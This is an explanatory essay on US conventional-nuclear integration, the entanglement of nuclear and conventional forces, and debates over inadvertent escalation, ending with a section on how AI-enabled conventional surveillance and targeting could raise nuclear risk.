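# Conventional-nuclear integration and the risk that military AI triggers nuclear escalation

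## What conventional-nuclear integration means and why the US military wants it

Conventional-nuclear integration (CNI) is the US military's practice of planning, training and exercising its conventional and nuclear forces together. It is meant for a regional war, for example over Taiwan or a NATO member in eastern Europe, in which the United States is winning with conventional weapons and a nuclear-armed opponent uses a few nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. The Pentagon made CNI a priority in 2018. It wants US forces to be able to keep fighting after such a strike, and it wants the opponent to know this in advance. Critics worry that conventional attacks could also lead to nuclear war. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces overlap, which critics call entanglement, so these attacks could damage or seem to threaten an opponent's nuclear weapons. Some critics think military AI adds to the danger.

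*Deterrence in the 21st Century*, by Peters, Anderson and Menke (2018) of the US National Defense University, tries to reconstruct why Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang might use nuclear weapons to limit their losses in a conventional war. All three governments have watched US-led coalitions assemble overwhelming force and topple rulers. Time favours the coalition, so an opponent that expects war has a reason to hit ports and airbases early. It may also think that US operations are fragile because they depend on a few transport hubs and some nervous allies, and that a small nuclear strike on ships or troops far from US soil would bring no nuclear reply. *Deterring, Countering, and Defeating Conventional-Nuclear Integration* (Anderson and McCue, 2021) adds a defensive motive, which is that leaders who think a lost battle could end their regime want something that guarantees at least a draw. Both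 articles infer these beliefs from weapons, exercises and official statements, and hedge many of the steps with "may" or "appear".

A state's nuclear threshold is the point at which it would use nuclear weapons, and strategists sort escalation by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to cross a threshold, as when it is losing a ground war and fires one low-yield nuclear weapon at the port where enemy reinforcements are landing. Escalation is inadvertent when a government intends an act but does not expect it to cross the opponent's threshold. For example, a navy hunting attack submarines might sink one that carries nuclear missiles, and the submarine's owner might mistake this for the start of a campaign against its nuclear deterrent. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a guidance fault sends a conventional missile into a nuclear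 base. CNI began as a response to deliberate escalation, but its critics mostly worry about inadvertent escalation.

### From the 2014 defence review to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

The US Army tried combining conventional and nuclear forces in the early Cold War, with divisions organised for the nuclear battlefield and a short-range nuclear rocket called the Davy Crockett. The practice faded after the Soviet collapse. Nuclear planning became confined to Strategic Command, the headquarters near Omaha that runs US nuclear forces, while regional commands such as European Command planned conventional wars. Attempts to bring the two back together drew criticism. In *An Integrated Approach to Deterrence Posture*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Mount and Vaddi write that the 2002 Nuclear Posture Review put nuclear and non-nuclear strike weapons in one category, and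 that critics on the left accused it of blurring the line between them. In 2013 new presidential guidance asked for more reliance on conventional strike, which critics on the right called an implausible substitute for nuclear weapons.

The present effort dates from the Obama years. In the 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review, then the Pentagon's periodic statement of strategy, officials wrote that nuclear forces help show opponents they "cannot escalate their way out of failed conventional aggression". John Warden's *Conventional-Nuclear Integration in the Next National Defense Strategy* (2020), written for the Center for a New American Security, cites that line as a sign of growing concern about limited nuclear attacks. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that US forces were poorly prepared for one. The regional commands lacked the expertise to plan conventional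 operations after an opponent's limited nuclear strike, and general military knowledge of nuclear weapons "does not exist" outside a few specialist groups. *Conventional-Nuclear Integration* (2021), by the defence consultant Gregory Giles, is the fullest public defence of the policy. It quotes these findings and describes the attitude behind them, which was that if an enemy used nuclear weapons, the fight would become Strategic Command's problem.

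In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration promised to "strengthen the integration of nuclear and non-nuclear military planning" and told the regional commands and the armed services to "plan, train, and exercise" for that purpose. It did not say what integration would involve. The Pentagon had still not published a definition by August 2021, when Giles wrote, and officers and analysts were using the term for several different things.

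### What the label covers

Much of the work involves preparing conventional forces to keep fighting after a nuclear strike. Lt. Gen. Richard Clark, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration, said in August 2020 that US forces must be able to "fight in, around, and through that environment", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Rethinks Relationship Between Conventional, Nuclear Weapons* reported. This means spreading aircraft and supplies over more bases, training units to cope with radiation, and protecting electronics against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Giles cites a military estimate that hardening equipment against the pulse adds 1 to 3 per cent to its cost if it is designed in from the start, and considerably more if it is retrofitted. Warden expects some resistance from conventional planners, because a dispersed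 force fights less efficiently in a war that never goes nuclear.

A second activity is preparing limited nuclear options, meaning small US nuclear strikes in a regional war that stop well short of an all-out exchange. The arsenal already holds weapons for this, including the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, a low-yield warhead that the first Trump administration deployed on submarine missiles. Giles considers these options as important as the resilience of conventional forces, and he objects to proposals that would let conventional preparations get ahead of nuclear ones.

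The most obvious institutional gap for CNI to close is in joint planning between the regional commands and Strategic Command. *The Conventional Force Perspective* (Saxton and Cancian, 2020) describes a small exercise that Defense Secretary Mark Esper joined in February 2020, in which Russia fired a low-yield weapon at a NATO target and the United States answered with a limited nuclear strike. The exercise took place at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and European Command, which would have had to fight the war, had no part in it. Saxton and Cancian also searched the manuals that every officer reads and found almost nothing about nuclear operations. The detail was in a specialist publication that the Joint Staff put online in June 2019 and took down a week later. Under that publication, a regional commander directs conventional forces and some aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs,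 while Strategic Command keeps all the strategic weapons. Mount and Vaddi think doctrine still leaves it unclear who would plan a nuclear strike in a regional war. Rehearsing the arrangement on a large scale is also risky. Saxton and Cancian point to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that in their telling almost set off a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, though historians dispute how close it came.

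CNI also includes identifying US conventional operations that might push an opponent towards nuclear use. Giles lists this as one of CNI's purposes. According to Mount and Vaddi, planners would have to consider how the other side might read target lists, missile trajectories, carrier movements, jamming, or a surveillance aircraft that it mistakes for something else. Both supporters and critics of CNI want this work done, but it is hard to tell from public documents how much of it the commands do.

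The term CNI can refer both to a US remedy and to the threat from opponents that it is supposed to counter, which makes the debate less clear. Anderson and McCue define CNI as a state's deliberate decision to combine conventional and nuclear-capable forces for military aims it could not reach with conventional forces alone. They treat it as one part of entanglement, which can also happen unintentionally, and they apply the term primarily to Russia, China and North Korea. Pakistan also fits the definition, since it plans to use short-range nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion. Russia stationed a cruise missile that can carry either kind of warhead alongside conventional missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. China's DF-26 missile can reach Guam, and the Pentagon says its crews can swap conventional and nuclear warheads quickly. An officer of the Chinese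 rocket force complained in 2017 that learning both roles was like "one person doing two jobs".

Some officials have extended the term to shared equipment, though a military can plan its conventional and nuclear operations together without running both through the same satellites. Adm. Charles Richard, who led Strategic Command in 2020, promised "a high degree of integration" between the next generation of nuclear and conventional command systems. Mount and Vaddi warn that an opponent that attacked such a system to gain an edge in a conventional battle might unintentionally disrupt US nuclear forces as well. They leave the question of whether the risk is worth taking to a policy review.

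### Whether CNI raises or lowers the nuclear threshold

People who argue about CNI's effect on the nuclear threshold often have different countries' thresholds in mind. Giles responds to the charge that CNI makes the United States more willing to use nuclear weapons. Clark said the aim was to raise the threshold for nuclear use "to the highest level possible", and his examples concerned what Russia, China or North Korea might do. A policy could have the intended effect on one side's threshold but not on the other's.

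The case for CNI rests on the claim that US opponents plan to use nuclear weapons early and in small numbers to escape a losing war. Clark thought this "very clear" from Russia's doctrine and the short-range weapons it has amassed. Mount and Vaddi report that leading specialists on Russia and China see little evidence for it. According to those specialists, Russian planners rely on conventional strikes to manage escalation and have no plan to use nuclear weapons to secure conquests. They also say that, under Chinese doctrine, it is doubtful that anyone could control a war past the nuclear threshold, which contradicts what Peters and colleagues suppose Beijing may believe. North Korea fits the theory somewhat better, although it is too weak to have much hope of holding conquered territory. Giles replies that officials have seen intelligence that academics have not. He may be right, but outsiders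 can't check, and the public evidence of missiles and exercises is stronger evidence of these states' ability to fight this way than of their intent. If the claim is wrong, US preparations could provoke the instability that planners hoped to prevent.

If the premise is right, an opponent gains little from a nuclear strike on forces that can withstand it and keep fighting, and so has less reason to launch one. This is the strongest part of the argument, and the critics accept most of it. Mount and Vaddi agree that deterrence may depend on the ability to operate after nuclear use. They object to maximising resilience, because it competes with other priorities for money and because an administration that relied less on battlefield nuclear weapons might need less of it.

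The agreement does not extend to limited nuclear options. Giles says that readiness to carry out small strikes reminds an opponent of the consequences of going first, and the Pentagon claimed in the 2018 posture review that flexible, low-yield options "will raise the nuclear threshold", as quoted in CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. The reasoning is that a president whose only possible reply is a massive strike might not reply at all, and an opponent could count on this. Critics respond that if a small weapon makes the threat believable because a president might really order its use, it also makes that order easier to contemplate. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that a government which builds more such weapons without ruling out first use is signalling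 that it intends to use them. Both sides could be right, since a more usable weapon could raise the opponent's nuclear threshold while lowering the American one.

Whether that trade is worth making depends largely on whether a small nuclear exchange would stay small. Kimball and Liang say there is no guarantee that it would. Peters and colleagues, who support CNI, argue that opponents are dangerous partly because they assume nuclear escalation can be controlled, yet a limited US strike makes sense only if Washington assumes something similar. Supporters can answer that a president who has already suffered a nuclear attack would face a worse choice if no small reply were available. That is a fair argument for retaliation, but it does not apply to first use, which US policy still allows in extreme circumstances. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a limited nuclear war with each other, so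 neither side of the debate can cite a precedent.

Much also depends on how the opponent interprets what it sees. Mount and Vaddi warn that CNI could turn a limited conventional war into a nuclear war if closer integration leads the opponent to mistake a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear one. Saxton and Cancian list effects in both directions and reach no conclusion. That seems right for CNI as a whole, but less so for its individual parts. Forces that can survive a strike and planners who look out for provocative operations probably do raise the threshold for nuclear use, but it is doubtful that the new nuclear options do.

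Mount and Vaddi propose to keep the integration and change its purpose. Writing for the incoming Biden administration, they asked for an "integrated concept of deterrence", meaning a strategy that uses both conventional and nuclear force to achieve allied aims "at the lowest possible level of escalation". Presidents would decide what nuclear weapons are for before commanders integrated anything, and the Pentagon would fold its separate nuclear posture review into its general defence strategy. Strategic Command staff, who had previously reviewed nuclear appendices to plans that others had written, would help to draft and revise the regional war plans at every level of conflict. The plans would contain enough non-nuclear options to reduce the pressure on a president to use nuclear weapons. Conventional commanders might have to leave some targets alone, or choose a less effective weapon or route,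 because the obvious choice could look like an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces. Giles also expects CNI to widen the choice of non-nuclear responses, but disagrees with Mount and Vaddi over whether to build up limited nuclear options at the same pace.

### The 2026 strategy review

The second Trump administration favors more options. Early in 2026 the Pentagon began a review of its nuclear strategy, led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. The review concerns the employment guidance, the president's instructions on how the military should plan to use nuclear weapons, which the Biden administration last revised in 2024. Colby has said the review is not another posture review.

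The official rationale is that opponents must understand that nuclear first use, "however limited", will fail to achieve their objectives, and that the president needs "credible, limited options" to counter it. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear deterrence, gave this rationale to Congress in April 2026 (Kadlec 2026, *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*). He promised that a new nuclear-armed cruise missile, carried by ships or submarines, would have a first, limited capability in the early 2030s. He also said that work on further regional options would concentrate on "the existing stockpile and existing platforms", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

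At Strategic Command's annual conference in Omaha on 5 August, Colby said he was more afraid of a regional conventional war in which someone used nuclear weapons locally and the fighting spread than of a mass attack on the United States. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes him as seeking "rationally employable, limited options" that would give the United States an advantage without drawing it into "an inexorable spiral". Liang takes this to mean more types of tactical weapon, which goes further than Kadlec did in April. NBC News reported the same day that the review would also play down damage limitation, the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Kimball and Liang oppose the new tactical weapons but would welcome this change. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda reads it more cautiously, as a decision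 to put off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time.

Neither Colby nor Adm. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, made clear whether the new options were meant for responding to a nuclear attack or for launching one first. Both said that declared policy had not changed, and Correll described the purpose as deterrence "first and foremost". Colby's earlier work suggests a wider role. In a 2022 report, he and a co-author recommended plans for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and China's defence industry.

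Colby told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 17 September that the "classified review of U.S. nuclear employment guidance", meant to increase the president's options, was still under way. *Panic as Pentagon quietly moves to expand Trump's 'nuclear options'* (2026), from the partisan news site Raw Story, quotes his testimony. No public announcement of the review's completion appears to have followed. Colby has said the Pentagon will not release the result, but the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of any changes 60 days before they take effect.

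The officials have largely dropped the CNI label, but the idea remains. The phrase does not appear in Kadlec's written statement or in the published quotations from Colby and Correll. Colby called for a deterrence strategy integrated with conventional forces. Correll wants what he described as "escalation maneuver", a range of options from non-kinetic means (those that do not use physical force, such as cyber operations) through conventional strikes to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond. This is close to what the 2018 review called for, with more emphasis on nuclear options.

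Correll also wants variety in the weapons that can reach a region, partly because it would create "ambiguity" for the other side about what is there. He told reporters that this would raise the threshold for an opponent considering nuclear use, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). That could happen if uncertainty makes the opponent cautious. Mount and Vaddi had instead urged a stronger line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and they thought US officials were right to call Russia's and China's mixing of the two an escalation risk. Colby's speech on the same day gives a reason to share their worry. He said leaders in a regional crisis might have very little time to decide, and one of them could mistake a military step for the prelude to an all-out attack and hit back much harder than the other side had foreseen,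 according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). An opponent that cannot tell which missiles in its region are nuclear has more opportunities to make that mistake.

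## Entanglement: how a conventional attack could start a nuclear war

Entanglement is the overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a Carnegie Endowment volume by American, Russian and Chinese specialists, divides it into three dimensions. First, some missiles and aircraft are dual-capable, so they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Second, nuclear and conventional forces share bases and support structures, as when missile submarines and attack submarines use the same port. Third, and most important according to the volume's editor, James Acton, non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces and their command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems, which include the radars, satellites and transmitters that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a reply.

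CNI is a way of planning, while entanglement is a property of the forces, and a country can have one without the other. The volume's Russian authors say the Soviet Union based its nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter attacks on the conventional forces.

CNI could make entanglement less dangerous. Acton argues in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that the split between the regional commands and Strategic Command makes it harder to notice how a conventional campaign might turn nuclear. A joint staff might recognise that a radar on the regional command's target list also warns Moscow of nuclear attack, and decide not to attack it. But CNI could add to the danger if commanders use the same bombers for nuclear signalling and conventional raids in one campaign. Acton (2020) suggests in *Is It a Nuke?* that the United States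 could keep some dual-capable bombers out of the conventional fighting, so that putting them on alert would be a clear nuclear warning. He also thinks that commanders short of aircraft might use them for conventional raids anyway. An opponent that had learned to treat those bombers as nuclear could then mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear attack.

### Acton's argument about command systems

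The worry is older than the term "entanglement". In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen argued that large conventional attacks on nuclear forces in a US-Soviet war could provoke anything from a demonstration shot to a full counterforce exchange, in which each side attacks the other's nuclear weapons and their command systems. Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) applied the idea to a US-China war. Talmadge wrote that Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that US conventional strikes were wearing down their nuclear arsenal, and might see limited nuclear escalation as "their least bad option". Kroenig and Massa quote both works in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), an Atlantic Council paper that rejects the theory.

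*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) shifted attention from the weapons to the command, control, communications and intelligence systems (C3I) behind them, many of which are in orbit or far from any likely battlefield. Acton condensed the argument into four premises in *For Better or for Worse* (2019). First, non-nuclear weapons, including anti-satellite missiles, cyber weapons and precise conventional munitions, pose a growing threat to C3I. Second, more and more C3I is dual-use, with the same satellite or radar serving both nuclear and conventional operations. Third, the United States has fewer back-up systems than it did in the Cold War, because it cut them to save money. Fourth, American, Russian and Chinese doctrines for conventional war all include attacks on the C3I that supports the other side's operations.

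Acton uses the term "incidental attacks" for non-nuclear attacks on dual-use C3I that are meant to weaken an opponent's conventional operations but also damage its nuclear command system. He concludes that they are becoming more likely and more harmful. He gives the example of defending the Baltic states, where NATO had few troops when he wrote and relied on reinforcing them quickly. The United States would therefore probably strike deep inside Russia, including at C3I, to give reinforcements time to arrive.

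The evidence for the premises is strongest for the United States, which acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars also support defences against conventional missiles. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, are certain that Russia's system has dual-use parts but say only that China's may. Acton found too little public information to judge whether either country has lost redundancy. Gallagher and Sankaran, in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, support his claim that the weapons' reach is growing. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in low orbit in 2007, and since then both China and Russia have been developing ways to interfere with satellites in much higher orbits, including early-warning satellites.

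### From a blinded satellite to nuclear use

Early-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a ballistic missile's burning engines, and can give the first indication of a nuclear attack. SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) explains that these satellites matter particularly to Russia and the United States, which are both ready to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. The American satellites also detect conventional missiles and alert regional missile defences.

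Suppose China is losing a conventional war over Taiwan because too few of its missiles are getting through those defences, so it disables the satellites. Washington has lost part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming, and it can't be sure why China disabled them. China might also do so before firing a few nuclear missiles at the United States, because the satellites help defend US territory too. If Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming, an error Acton calls misinterpreted warning, it might respond with nuclear threats or bomb anti-satellite weapons deeper inside China than it had struck before. Acton describes a Russian version of the scenario in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, in which Moscow only wants to get conventional missiles past defences in Europe, but to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

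The attack could lead to escalation even if Washington does not expect a nuclear strike. US plans for damage limitation combine attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces with missile defences. Finding mobile missiles takes sophisticated command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I) systems. If officials saw the US losing these systems, they might fear that they could not limit the damage if the war turned nuclear later, and so feel pressure to act while they still could. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window. In a preface added after publication, he stressed that such operations would almost certainly fail, because Russia and China would still be able to retaliate after absorbing an attack, but that leaders might not understand this or might be reluctant to give up the option. If the Pentagon's current review does play down damage limitation, as NBC News reported in August 2026,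 this route to escalation would become less likely.

Crisis instability, in which a state fears that an enemy is about to destroy its nuclear forces, is easier to imagine in Russia than in the United States, whose arsenal is hard to destroy. Acton expected Russia's early-warning satellites to help it detect American conventional hypersonic weapons once the United States deployed them. If the United States disabled the satellites for that reason, Moscow might take this as the precursor to a counterforce strike and start preparing its intercontinental missiles for launch, write Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, the Russian contributors to Acton and colleagues' 2017 volume. Under standard procedures, Russia would probably not fire the missiles until ground-based radars confirmed an attack or the enemy destroyed those radars. It might also disperse its mobile missiles or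 make nuclear threats, and in an extreme case it might carry out a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States into stopping.

Cyber operations could have similar effects without destroying anything. A country that finds foreign code in its early-warning network may not be able to tell whether the code is meant to spy on the network or disable it, and could respond to espionage as if it were sabotage.

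Both foreign teams in the 2017 volume have doubts about how such a crisis would begin. Arbatov and his co-authors think early-warning satellites would probably be left untouched in a non-nuclear war, though they say it is difficult to be certain. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, believe that the United States overestimates how likely China is to attack satellites and might overreact to ambiguous signs of an attack. But they also report that some Chinese experts have recommended destroying American early-warning satellites to help conventional missiles get through.

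Zhao and Li consider the overall risk real and growing, but somewhat lower than many foreign experts believe. Most Chinese experts fully trust their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American talk of escalation is meant to hold back China's military modernisation. Russian strategists tend to assume that any use of nuclear weapons would be a rational decision. Acton thinks this confidence makes inadvertent escalation more likely, since leaders who don't believe it can happen take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst in a war.

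### Mistaking the warhead before launch

Dual-capable weapons create another danger, which Acton calls pre-launch ambiguity. Before launch, a state may not know, or may misjudge, whether an opponent's missile or aircraft is carrying a nuclear weapon. Most of the earlier debate concerned missiles in flight, when the target state has only minutes and its leaders can do little except wait or launch nuclear weapons. A mobile missile may be visible in the field for weeks before launch, which leaves time for threats, alerts and pre-emptive attacks that leaders would find easier to order than a nuclear launch.

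China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The United States could mistake a conventionally armed DF-26 for a nuclear-armed one, conclude that China was considering using nuclear weapons, and act aggressively to make it back down. It could also mistake a nuclear-armed DF-26 for a conventional one and destroy it. Beijing might then think that a campaign against its nuclear forces had begun, particularly because some Chinese strategists, according to Acton, expect the United States to destroy China's nuclear missiles one by one and call each strike an "accident".

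Russia's Iskander-M, a short-range ballistic missile, creates the same problem in Kaliningrad. By 2020, satellite images had shown a renovated military site there with partly buried bunkers behind triple fencing. The site looked suitable for nuclear warheads, but the images could not show whether it held any. Warheads are small and easy to conceal, so even if NATO were sure in peacetime that Kaliningrad had none, it could lose that certainty in a crisis.

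Governments have made both kinds of mistake. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the CIA identified all the Soviet coastal-defence missiles in Cuba as conventional, when some were nuclear and had about eighty warheads between them. The US military then planned an invasion of the island without knowing about these warheads. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter and suspected that the ship was carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. Acton argues that it probably wasn't. The suspicion contributed to a US nuclear alert, which may have led Moscow to begin its own. An unreliable radiation detector caused that error, not a dual-capable missile, so the case is better evidence of how governments react to a false alarm than of how often ambiguous missiles would cause one.

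Militaries have reasons to keep such weapons anyway. A missile or aircraft that does two jobs is cheaper than two that do one each, and it gives commanders more flexibility. Some officials, including Adm. Correll in August 2026, also think that ambiguity deters. Acton accepts that a leader who is unsure what a missile carries may hesitate to attack it, but he thinks leaders under pressure usually assume that the weapon is nuclear. During the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted on assuming that Soviet MiG-21 fighters had nuclear weapons, without clear evidence, while President Kennedy thought they probably carried ordinary bombs. An opponent that made McNamara's assumption about American missiles in its region might back off, as Correll hopes, or it might put its nuclear forces on alert.

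### The case against the theory

Kroenig and Massa argue that the theory's supporters never properly explain the last step, in which a leader decides to use nuclear weapons. In their view, most versions depend on "use it or lose it", the idea that a government which expects to lose its arsenal will fire it first. They reply that such a government could instead surrender, negotiate, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse its missiles or make nuclear threats. Firing first at a country with a second-strike capability would risk provoking the attack it was trying to avoid. A limited strike would not help much either, because it frightens the enemy mainly through the threat of a larger one, and a state with a vulnerable arsenal can't make that threat convincingly.

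They also doubt that the target state would have time to launch before the attack arrived. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that appears on radar 100 kilometres away will arrive in six minutes. In that time the state would have to identify it, inform its leaders, reach a decision and launch.

Kroenig and Massa's first historical case is the Korean War, in which American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional raids while US leaders were making nuclear threats. In 1991 the United States attacked Iraq with dual-capable B-52s and cruise missiles and wrecked its command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India sent dual-capable Mirage 2000s against Pakistani forces in 1999 and bombed Pakistan with them in 2019. None of these attacks led to nuclear use, and Kroenig and Massa conclude that states can keep attacking each other's dual-capable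 weapons and dual-use systems "with little fear of inadvertent nuclear escalation".

These cases are reasonable evidence that leaders don't panic at the sight of a dual-capable aircraft, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after losing their early-warning satellites. Acton had already answered a similar argument about American cruise missiles by pointing out that the United States had fired them near Russia but never at Russia. Kroenig and Massa concede that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other, and they call Iraq "an imperfect analogue". The six-minute calculation applies to an attack already under way, and Acton also thinks a nuclear response at that stage is unlikely.

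The objection about the last step is harder to answer, because Acton often writes of an escalation spiral without saying exactly what would make a leader choose nuclear use. His best reply is that nobody has to go straight from a damaged radar to a nuclear launch. Several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and making nuclear threats, are steps that Acton expects the other side to mistake for preparations to attack. Misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window could also lead to escalation without anyone fearing the loss of an arsenal. A spiral of alerts and threats is therefore plausible, but someone would still have to decide to use a nuclear weapon, which nobody did in the crises of 1962 and 1973.

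Governments take the possibility seriously, at least in official documents. In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Panda and Acton cite a 2019 Pentagon report that acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures".

In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper for a study supporting Strategic Command, Bahney and Péczeli agree with the sceptics that the major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They also think Russia would probably understand that an attack on a mainly conventional base did not signal an overwhelming nuclear strike. They are much more worried about dual-use command systems. Jamming or hacking these early in a crisis would be tempting, because the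 damage can be reversible, nobody dies directly, the public doesn't see it, and the victim may not know at once who is responsible. Military planners might not foresee the effects on nuclear forces, and civilian leaders might not understand them. Treating weapons and command systems separately fits the evidence better than general alarm about entanglement or general dismissal of it. The historical cases are mostly about aircraft and missiles, and when Kroenig and Massa wrote, they could find no blinding attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state.

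Kroenig and Massa add that entanglement may help keep the peace. China's many dual-capable missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy before it could be confident of disarming China, whether or not the theory of inadvertent escalation is right. Kroenig and Massa also suggest that an attacker might leave dual-use systems alone for fear of escalation, but they acknowledge that this works only to the extent that leaders believe the theory. According to Zhao and Li, China did not mix its forces to deter attacks, but it is discovering that the mixture is useful and is reluctant to undo it.

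### Acton's remedies

For this reason, and because of the cost, Acton doubts that states will give up dual-capable weapons or separate their forces. He first proposes measures that a country can take alone. Governments would set up teams of civilian specialists to review war plans and weapons purchases for the risk of escalation, and to advise leaders in a crisis. Posen had made a similar proposal and admitted that organisational reform might seem an "odd" answer to the problem. US officials would also have to consider a formal risk assessment before authorising a strike with or against dual-capable weapons.

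In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress asked the Pentagon to report on how it takes inadvertent escalation into account. Panda and Acton complain that the Pentagon left the word "inadvertent" out of the report's title and concentrated on the danger that opponents would underestimate American resolve or capabilities. It paid little attention to the possibility that opponents would overestimate how ambitious US war aims were.

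Better equipment might also help. Bahney and Péczeli suggest building early-warning satellites whose sensors are too coarse to be of much use for anything except detecting launches. An opponent might be able to verify this limit by observing the satellite. Separate command systems for nuclear and conventional operations would be expensive, and Bahney and Péczeli warn that they could make matters worse. An opponent that did not believe the systems were separate might attack the nuclear one, thinking it also served conventional forces.

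Other measures need the opponent's cooperation. Acton wants the United States to propose that it, Russia and China declare which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or dual-capable, and that none of them acquire intercontinental missiles whose warheads others can't identify. He has also suggested an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important C3I satellites, and a norm against cyber interference with C3I. He concedes both would be very hard to define and put into practice, and in 2019 he thought even starting serious talks would be a breakthrough.

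In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States tried to protect its nuclear C3I by threatening possible nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on it. Acton agrees that opponents need to know the risks of attacking these systems, but he would prefer less bellicose language because he considers the threat disproportionate and thinks opponents may dismiss it as bluster. Kroenig and Massa also want the United States to reconsider the threat. They argue that if it is hard to believe that Russia or China would start a nuclear war over an attack on dual-use systems, it may be just as hard to believe that the United States would.

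## How AI in conventional forces could add to the danger

Military AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no government put it into nuclear weapons or nuclear command systems. In a conventional war, software that finds missile launchers, proposes targets or advises commanders affects what an opponent loses, what it fears and how quickly both sides have to decide. Where conventional and nuclear forces overlap, some of those effects will extend to the nuclear forces.

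This goes further than Acton's 2018 argument, which concerns the vulnerability of C3I to non-nuclear weapons and does not depend on AI. Other researchers extended the argument to AI. James Johnson's 2022 article *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* examined how AI in advanced conventional weapons might affect inadvertent escalation. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks as one of three areas of concern, alongside nuclear command systems and the balance between nuclear arsenals.

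In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus on AI outside nuclear systems. They take the idea of entanglement partly from Acton and argue that AI could increase the danger, especially if it leads either side to believe that a conventional attack is likely to succeed. For example, a state might use AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer leave open whether AI creates new risks or worsens old ones. This example suggests that it worsens old ones, since the same cyberattack would be just as dangerous if human hackers carried it out without AI.

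Most public debate has been about AI in nuclear command. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls that focus narrow and finds the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions arguably more worrying. The Pentagon's priorities support this view. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" there to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and conventional operations. The boundary between conventional and nuclear systems is also hard to draw. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, far more ordinary networks and sensors feed into them or could.

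### Missiles and submarines that seem easier to find

Mobile missiles and submarines give a country a second-strike capability mainly because they are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how AI might make them easier to find by improving intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Drones could watch missile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report passing missile submarines.

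If the side with this information also has accurate conventional weapons, the owner of the missiles may fear losing them to a non-nuclear attack. In a crisis it might disperse them, let local commanders decide when to launch, prepare to launch on warning, or in the worst case fire first. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the side with the better ISR may become bolder about attacking nuclear forces. The fear also matters in peacetime. They think China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on attacks from the air as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft.

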